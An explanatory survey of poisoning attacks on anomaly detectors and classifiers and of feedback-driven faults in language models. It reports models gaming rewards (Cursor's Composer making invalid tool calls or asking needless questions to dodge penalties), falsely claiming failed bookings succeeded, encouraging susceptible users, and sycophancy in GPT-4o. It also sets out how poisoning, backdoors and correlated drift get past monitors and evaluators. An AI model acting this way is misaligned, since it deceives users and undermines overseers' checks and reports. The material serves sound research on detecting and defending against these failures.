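Network anomaly detectors often learn without labels. They model normal traffic and raise an alarm when new traffic departs from it. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in traffic across a network's links. The detector subtracts the traffic those patterns explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

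PCA bases its patterns on variation in traffic, so an attacker can mislead it by adding variation. In this study, the attacker controls one site on the network and sends varying amounts of junk traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood. This pulls one of the learned patterns towards that route, so when the flood comes, the patterns explain most of it and the remainder stays small. The more effective of two versions added the most chaff when the first link was already busy, which exaggerated existing swings in traffic.

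The researchers tested this on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. They trained the detector on one week's poisoned traffic and used it on the next week's. When trained on clean data instead, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by about 4% doubled the miss rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%, so the detector still caught most floods after a single week of poisoning.

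The attacker did better by working gradually: raising the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks brought the chance of evading detection to 50%. *ANTIDOTE*, the follow-up study by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), calls this the Boiling Frog method, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. In that study, operators clean the data before each weekly retraining by removing whatever the current detector has flagged. This fails because the cleaning depends on the same model that the attacker is changing. It may remove a large dose of chaff, but a small dose can get through and widen what the next detector accepts, which makes room for a larger dose the week after.

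The follow-up also tested a defence that replaces variance with a measure based on medians. A few extreme values can greatly change a variance but hardly move a median, and poisoning had little effect on the new detector. When there was no attack, the new detector was almost as accurate as the original.

Such methods work best when the poisoned records look extreme, which a careful attacker can avoid. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a quantity, which industry uses for tasks such as monitoring aircraft engines. The attacker makes smaller changes to more records, so each does less damage but is less likely to be detected. These attacks got past leading defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one. The researchers also argue that attackers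 may control a large share of the data, because many sensors come from the same few suppliers and share the same weaknesses. They did not test anomaly detectors, but the point about shared weaknesses applies to any system that learns from sensors.

### How far an attacker can push a running mean

The effect of the attacker's share is easiest to see in a detector that tracks a single number, such as the length of a request. It keeps a running mean $m$ and accepts any point within a distance $r=10$ of it. Each update gives new data a weight $a$ and the old mean a weight $1-a$. Normal traffic centres on 0. The attacker supplies a fraction $f$ of the accepted points and places each of them at $m+r$, as far in the desired direction as the detector allows. On average, an update changes the mean to

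$$m_{\text{next}}=(1-a)m+a\big[(1-f)\cdot 0+f(m+r)\big]=m(1-a+af)+afr.$$

The attacker's points always lie a distance $r$ ahead of the mean, so their push stays the same. Normal traffic pulls the mean back towards 0, and this pull grows as the mean moves away. The two balance when

$$m=\frac{fr}{1-f}.$$

| Attacker's share of accepted points | Where the mean settles | Farthest point the detector then accepts |
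|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 10.53 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |

An attacker with 5% of the points can therefore continue for years and gain almost nothing. To make the detector accept a request at 12, an attacker must bring the mean to 2, which takes about 17% of the points.

The weight $a$ does not appear in the result, because it affects only how fast the mean moves. With $f$ at 30%, the mean moves halfway to its final value in about 99 updates if $a$ is 0.01, and in about 990 if $a$ is 0.001. Slower learning gives people more time to notice the attack, but it does not reduce the eventual damage.

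When the attacker's share is 50%, the mean settles at 10, and normal traffic at 0 is on the edge of what the detector accepts. If the mean goes any further, the detector begins to reject normal traffic, which then no longer moves the mean back. Once the attacker supplies every accepted point, the mean moves by $ar$ at each update, with no limit on the total distance. Real traffic is spread out around its centre, so the detector would start to reject some of it sooner, and each rejection would increase the attacker's share of the accepted points.

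*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proved the same limit for detectors that average many measurements at once. It also added a rule to prevent the runaway: if false alarms exceed a set rate, the detector returns to a safe version and stops learning. With that rate set at 0.5%, the 5% attacker's maximum in the example is 0.58 by the paper's formula, instead of 0.53.

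They then tested the theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They measured how far each attack lay outside the detector's boundary and calculated the share of traffic needed to make the detector accept it, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of the attack that needed 15.2%, the poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, as the formula predicted. Buying 15% of the traffic to a busy website would be expensive, and an attack that looked less like normal traffic would need a larger share. The calculated shares were low partly because every attack tested lay less than a fifth of the radius beyond the boundary.

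The limit also depends on a steady supply of honest traffic. When the attacker controlled all the new data, fewer than 90 poisoned requests were enough against a detector trained on 250. A detector that never discards old points is much safer, because each new point has less effect than the last. To move its centre by three radii, an attacker needs at least 19 times as many points as the detector started with, compared with three times as many for a detector that keeps a fixed number of points. However, never discarding points also makes a detector adjust poorly to changes in normal traffic, which are the reason for retraining it.

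Unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker's share of the data determines whether the attack succeeds in this model, because every normal request pulls the running mean back.

### Why rare categories need far less data

The attacker's influence on a boundary depends on their share of the data used to set it. If a detector keeps a separate baseline for each service, an attacker who wants 20% of the accepted points must send 250,000 requests a day to a service that gets a million normal ones, but only five to a payroll server that gets 20. The attacker's share can also change with the time of day. Suppose an attacker sends 50 requests a minute to a site that gets 950 normal ones a minute during the day and 50 at night. The attacker's share rises from 5% by day to 50% at night, so by morning a detector that updates continuously could lose most of the protection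 that its many honest users had provided.

Attackers can also hide an action by reporting many other rare events. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* considers a detector that many computers train together by pooling records of which programs launch which others. The detector treats a launch as suspicious if it hardly ever occurs elsewhere. An attacker who controls one of the computers can report many odd but irrelevant launches, which fill the rare end of the scale and shift the thresholds so that a launch must be rarer to raise an alarm. The detector may then rate the attacker's own launch as merely unusual, even though it has no record of it.

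Fraud detection seems particularly exposed for this reason, although none of these experiments used payment records. A bank that learns each customer's usual spending may have only thirty payments a month from that customer. A thief who makes eight small purchases without raising an alarm then supplies about a fifth of that month's accepted records. If the bank asks the customer to confirm a doubtful payment and the thief has the customer's phone, the thief can also answer "yes" and get a fraudulent payment labeled as legitimate. Comparing customers with one another should help the bank against the small purchases but does little against false confirmations.

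Abrupt fraud is easier to catch than gradual fraud. When the price of Bitcoin rose in 2017, criminals used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. According to Bursztein, an existing anomaly detector helped Google curb the abuse because a machine's resource use changes drastically once it starts mining. Criminals who increased their use gradually over several rounds of retraining would have looked more like a growing business.

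### How accuracy can hold steady while one attack disappears

A developer who checks only overall accuracy may miss these changes. Suppose a malware classifier examines a million files, 10,000 of them malicious, and judges 99% of all files correctly. Fifty of the malicious files belong to one malware family. If poisoning makes the classifier miss that whole family, all of which it previously caught, accuracy falls from 99% to 98.995%. The share of malware it catches falls by only half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

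The focused attack on SpamBayes had the same advantage. A test that rejects training emails that make the filter less accurate caught every email containing a dictionary, but it could not distinguish the focused emails from ordinary spam because the message they targeted had not yet arrived.

A backdoor can leave measured accuracy unchanged, because ordinary test data lacks the trigger that activates it. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues studied a network intrusion detector and a classifier for Android malware. In the attack they consider, the attacker adds a hidden trigger to harmless samples, which keep their correct label. The model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, and the attacker later adds it to malware.

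Some developers watch for drift by tracking the model's error rate on recent data. This can miss poisoned samples, because the model may classify them correctly, in which case the error rate does not rise. Other methods measure how far new records lie from old ones. These methods can detect that poisoned samples are unusual but may treat them as legitimate change, such as traffic from a newly installed application, and select them for retraining. Developers cannot solve this by rejecting all unfamiliar data, because a detector that is never trained on new applications will keep raising false alarms about them.

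Yudin and colleagues propose to tell poisoned samples from merely new ones by adding random noise to each sample and observing how the model's scores change. Noise tends to break a trigger, so the scores should change more for a sample that depends on one. The noise has to be strong enough to damage the trigger but weak enough to leave ordinary samples recognisable. The results were encouraging, though the researchers call them preliminary. They also describe an earlier attack, Jigsaw, whose trigger works only on a chosen subset of a class, such as one family of malware, so a developer who found the trigger and tried it on other malware might see nothing wrong.

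## When ordinary feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Sincere feedback can also make a model worse. People react to what they notice and like, and the answer may still be wrong. Someone may thank a chatbot for a flight booking that never went through, or give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan. Such reactions are probably harder to filter out than an attacker's false ratings, because they come from ordinary accounts and there is no campaign to detect.

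### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for pleasing people at the expense of the truth or their own interests.

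OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with other changes, including some to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. The ratings are therefore one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed them and kept the other changes.

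A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI does not publish its own.) If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{candid}=0.8-0.2w,\qquad \text{flattering}=0.6+0.3w.$$

Training favours flattery over candour once $w$ exceeds 0.4. A change that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.25 stays below that threshold, and so would a second change of the same size if the developer tested it alone. Together they raise $w$ to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery.

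Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to confirm this. It went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

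The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so a model that had become better at winning approval would be expected to do well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, add that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful before testing them on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred it and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing among candidates this way gives flattery an advantage on top of any it gained in training.

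The two accounts differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. The reporters also explain the problem more simply, saying OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This fits the company's account of a weakened primary signal but leaves out the other changes.

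Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI first softened the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

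The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What people approve of

Experiments suggest that a preference for agreement is common enough to affect ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, who rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue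 with. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat their approval as a sign of usefulness.

Ratings from a deployed chatbot show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from late 2024 to late 2025. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

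Approval was also above average when the conversation showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, and in these conversations they often expressed regret, for instance over sending a message that Claude had drafted. Users rated harmful conversations lower when they had recognised the harm.

Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, the most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

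A reward model can weaken the effect of users' preference for such answers on the main model. The same researchers took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts. Picking from more responses did not substantially change the share of answers that made a judgement or decision for the user. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that this reward model neither favoured such answers, as users did, nor penalised them.

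### Behaviour aimed at susceptible users

When a few users reward a harmful answer and most punish it, their ratings need not cancel out if the model can tell the two groups apart. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made as few as 2% of these users likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging them.

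The trained model encouraged the susceptible 2% of users and gave appropriate advice to most of the others. This earns the most approval, because each group gets the answer it likes. Sensible ratings from the other 98% did not prevent the encouragement, because the model learned from them how to answer a different kind of person. The behavior resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a type of user, although nobody planted it. It also appeared when the model was not told that the susceptible users were gullible.

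When 2% of the users were susceptible, public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the trained model, which scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

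In another setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so over several rounds of training it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which a filter that looks for lies would have trouble detecting.

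Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often real users would teach a model to behave that way. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same kinds of behaviour. The later Claude ratings support the premise that some people approve of harmful answers, but they are not evidence that any company's model has learned to single those people out.

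### Polite thanks for failed work

Most such studies cover only a few rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models that learned every night for up to a year. Each of the 127 runs started with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful, plus some recent lessons from earlier nights.

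Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model received a request, searched for a product, and either bought one or gave up after 15 steps. Kongsilp compared five ways of deciding which attempts to learn from. The scores below come from a fixed set of 50 test tasks and run from 0 to 100. Each is the day 14 average of four or five lives in which a simulated user reacted plainly to the result.

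| What decided whether to learn from an attempt | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own measure of success | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error by a fixed rule | 41.6 |
| The model's review of its own work | 27.0 |
| The same review, with the user's words in view | 23.1 |
| A separate frozen judge that read the request and the user's reaction | 39.7 |

Models that never trained scored 14.2. A later experiment included the frozen judge and the same kind of user, and the shop's own measure led to nearly the same score as before.

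Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. The lives without the user's words averaged 55 on day 7 and about half that a week later. Kongsilp ran five more lives for a year with the user's words included. They ended at an average of 5, with three at zero. One life that learned from the shop's measure finished the year at 61.

The frozen judge was meant to prevent this. It was a second small model, trained beforehand on people's recorded reactions, and its weights stayed fixed throughout each life, so the working model could not change the standard it was judged by. That standard could still be wrong, as became clear when Kongsilp introduced users who reacted more like real people and sometimes politely thanked the model for a failed attempt.

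A second version of the judge mistook some of these thanks for approval, and three of the five lives using it collapsed after their first night. In one case, a shopper asked for men's size 6.5 loafers under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence. Each of the three models had learned from one to three such goodbyes.

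The three collapsed models did not recover. They had learned to stop buying, so nearly every later attempt failed. When a model bought nothing, the simulated user gave up and left about half the time, and whenever the judge mistook another of these goodbyes for a success, it added a failed attempt to the next night's training data. Over two weeks, failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of the data these models were trained on.

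The third version of the judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. For much the same reason, the Qwen Team told its judge to choose neutral when in doubt. On recorded reactions, the third version misread 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as success, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by the lives that learned from the shop's measure. The fifth collapsed after one misread goodbye on the first night.

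The scores of the four surviving lives then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60. The judge had kept out almost all failures, and only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. They had received about two lessons a day, against 20 or 21 for the models that learned from the shop's measure. In an earlier experiment, lives with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks, so a shortage of lessons may not explain the decline. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests investigating it by limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day.

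### When the user cannot see the result

A judge can also classify the user's reaction correctly and still accept failures. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service desk that stores results in a database the customer never sees. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the model failed to do so, and the customer called the service perfect. The third judge correctly classified this as approval. Across these lives, 80% of the conversations that judge accepted were failures.

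How much a thank-you reveals depended on the task. In conversations before any training, the judge found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks it was the other way round, with approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. If we assume that a fifth of attempts succeed, the share of approved retail attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.50}{0.2\times0.50+0.8\times0.06}\approx0.68.$$

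The same calculation for airline tasks gives about 5%. This may be partly because some airline requests break the rules, so the right response is to refuse, and customers rarely give thanks for a refusal. Improving how the judge reads customers' words would not solve this, because customers do not know whether the work was done properly.

The larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. Bad lessons may not explain all of that decline, because models of the same size that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, and they got worse at other kinds of work. The smaller models declined less when they learned from customers, from 21% to 15%.

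### How much weight the small models can bear

Kongsilp reports a correlation of −0.81, across 97 WebShop lives, between the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons and its score on day 14. (At −1, the ranking by failures would be the exact reverse of the ranking by score.) The correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a collapsed model can produce only failures to learn from. It also depends partly on the lives that learned from true outcomes, which had no failed lessons and high scores. Without them, the correlation is −0.61.

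The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a frozen judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

These lives are weak evidence of how fast a large commercial model would decline. Every user was simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the WebShop users' behaviour, then built the third judge after seeing how those users had fooled the second. Most conditions had only three to five lives. The skill was also very simple, since the models mainly learned to buy something at all. With the shop's measure as judge, training raised the share of test tasks in which they did so from 19% to 99% but hardly changed the quality of the purchases. A single bad lesson among the six or fewer that a model received on its first night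 could undo such a habit, but one misleading reaction among millions would not ruin a company's model.

Politeness could still bias a large dataset, because it pushes the labels in one direction, so more data would not average it out. A larger judge may not help much either. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled training data for the third judge classified half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had written them.

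### Cursor's two faulty rewards

Programmers can often check whether code works, so Cursor's users can judge a result better than the airline customers could. Cursor still had problems twice because of how it turned their reactions into rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe both cases as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what its developer wanted.

Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, for instance when trying to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

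Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. A real attempt is then worth

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. The broken call is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half, and training makes the model give up on exactly the harder tasks where users need help. Cursor corrected this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

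The other fault arose because Cursor based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though it does not say what the new rule is. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply. Simply penalizing questions would have been a poor remedy, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request.

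Both faults did damage because of how the developer treated cases without a verdict, as happens with spam that nobody reports. Neither required any user to give misleading feedback.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, since the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores the data, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test reveals the problem. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report. Cursor's short training cycle should also help, because the company can correct a faulty reward within hours of finding it.

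The argument holds best when users can see the fault and the developer looks beyond the ratings. The GPT-4o case partly supports it, since after the release, public complaints exposed within days what OpenAI's prepared tests had missed. But users in the A/B test had approved of the same model. In Cursor's case of the missing edits, Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the problem and mention no user complaints. Some faults, such as the missing certificate check in Hillel and colleagues' rating attack, would probably produce no complaints at all.

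## How one fault spreads to later models and to the checks on them

A fault in one version of a model can outlast that version in two ways. The developer may train the next version on the model's outputs, which passes the fault on. The developer may also use the same log to train the model, the reward model and the monitors and to build the test set, so that the systems meant to catch the fault share it.

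### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fault through several versions of the company's models. The fault was accidental and mostly funny, but a poisoned pattern could spread the same way. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time.

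The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for the one called "Nerdy" asked for playful language. A new analysis found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

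OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

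Reusing the outputs probably made this worse. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward led the model to mention creatures more often in its training attempts, some of those attempts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model became even more likely to mention creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

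OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that hides the habit without changing the model's weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

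OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the habit came from reused outputs. Those outputs also came from training runs rather than from production logs of customer conversations. But a company that fine-tunes on its logged responses can pass its deployed model's habits to the next version in the same way.

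A planted pattern would be much harder to notice than the goblins, which employees reported because they were conspicuous and odd. Code that skips a certificate check looks ordinary. OpenAI could also search for the word "goblin", whereas model-written data can pass on traits that no word search would find.

### Why a habit spreads beyond the prompt that taught it

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin problem under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the others. They did the same for sycophancy, reward hacking and unusually short reasoning, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. A habit taught under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to the other prompts, while habits taught under some other prompts appeared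 mostly under the prompt used in training.

The researchers think this depends on the model's default persona, the character it shows without special instructions. If a training prompt produces nearly the same persona, training changes something that the model uses under every prompt. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from the default. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed limited to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

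They also reduced the distance by first training a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt, the behaviour was only 5.6 percentage points more common there than under other prompts, compared with 26 points without the earlier step. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so closeness to the default can't fully explain the spread. Still, the experiment suggests that one round of retraining can affect how far a habit learned in the next round spreads.

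### Retraining on what users choose

In the goblin case, OpenAI's own reward and data selection sustained the fault. On some platforms, users instead choose which outputs are kept. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, ICML 2025) analyses what happens when some of those users are malicious. A *self-consuming* model is one that its developer trains on its own earlier outputs.

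In their model of retraining, the platform shows a user several outputs, such as images, and the user picks one. The next version trains on the picks. Each output $x$ has an appeal $u(x)$ to honest users, who pick it with a probability proportional to that appeal. A fraction $\phi$ of the users are malicious and choose in the same way by a different appeal, $v(x)$. If each user chooses from a very large number of outputs, the share of output $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ in one version to

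$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{u(x)}{\mathbb{E}[u]}+\phi\,\frac{v(x)}{\mathbb{E}[v]}\right]$$

in the next, where the averages $\mathbb{E}$ are over the current version's outputs. Multiplying both sides by $u(x)$ and adding up over all outputs gives the change in average appeal to honest users:

$$\Delta\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-\phi)\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\mathbb{E}[u]}+\phi\,\frac{\text{Cov}(u,v)}{\mathbb{E}[v]}.$$

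The variance cannot be negative, so honest users' choices raise the average appeal as long as the outputs differ. The covariance is negative when malicious users favour what honest users dislike. Wei and Zhang prove similar bounds for any number of options. If the covariance is zero or positive, the model still converges on what honest users like best. If it is negative, the average may fluctuate or stay below its maximum.

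Suppose a model draws planes and trucks in equal numbers. Honest users find planes three times as appealing as trucks, and malicious users have the opposite preference. If 20% of users are malicious, the share of planes rises to 65% after one round and eventually approaches 100%, so the attack only delays the result. If more than 25% are malicious, trucks never disappear, because malicious users keep choosing them however rare they become. At 40%, the model settles at 70% planes.

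Wei and Zhang then designed an attack that a company could use to damage a rival. The company asks its own users which of the rival's outputs they prefer, assuming that both companies' users have similar tastes. It calculates which preferences to reverse to make the covariance as negative as possible without the choices looking abnormal. Hired users enter the altered preferences on the rival's platform, and the company repeats the calculation as the rival's model changes. The attackers need only public voting or ranking tools.

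The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Simulated users liked airplanes best, then cars, and so on down to trucks. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and trained on 25,000 selected from them. With unaltered preferences, it produced more and more airplanes. When the researchers reversed 20% of the preferences at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, though results varied widely between runs. When they used their calculation to choose which 20% to reverse, the model produced mainly the classes users liked least. The pictures did not look noticeably worse, so a check on image quality would have missed the attack.

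Other researchers recommend mixing in real data to stop models from degrading when they train on their own outputs. In this case, adding real data moved the outputs back towards the mix of classes in the original photographs but did not restore what users preferred. Even if there were no further damage, the developer would lose the benefit of the feedback.

These results show a weakness in a simplified kind of retraining, but they provide little evidence of how often companies could exploit it. The simulated users cared only about the class of an image, and the attacker knew what fraction of the reversals would succeed. A fifth of all preferences would also be a lot for an attacker to control on a large service.

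### When the checks drift too

*Correlated drift* occurs when several models or checks drift in the same direction because they learned from the same records. Suppose a travel company's assistant falsely confirms cancellations and its customers praise the service, as the customer did in Kongsilp's airline test. The next assistant learns to give this answer more often, the reward model learns to score it highly, and a monitor that flags unusual replies learns to treat it as normal. If the company builds its test set from well-rated conversations, the false answer may even be marked as correct. The assistant, reward model, monitor and test set then agree because they all rely on the same customers' mistake.

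More models do not solve this. Suppose five models each estimate the quality of an answer with an error whose variance is 8. If the errors are independent, the average of the five estimates has variance $8/5=1.6$ and a standard deviation of 1.26. Now suppose half of each model's variance comes from a fault in a shared log and is the same for all five. Averaging reduces only the other half, so the variance is

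$$4+\frac{4}{5}=4.8,$$

and the standard deviation is 2.19. Adding models trained on the same log can never bring it below 2.

| Number of models | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

The same arithmetic gives an effective number of independent models. If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, it is

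$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.7.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all evaluators shifts their average without making them disagree, so disagreement among the models does not reveal it. In the example, the spread between the five estimates reflects only the unshared variance of 4. An operator who estimated the average's standard deviation from that spread would get about 0.89, less than half the true figure. Poisoning could be worse than this random error, because the attacker would choose the direction of the shift.

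### How far language models share their errors

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When the researchers used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

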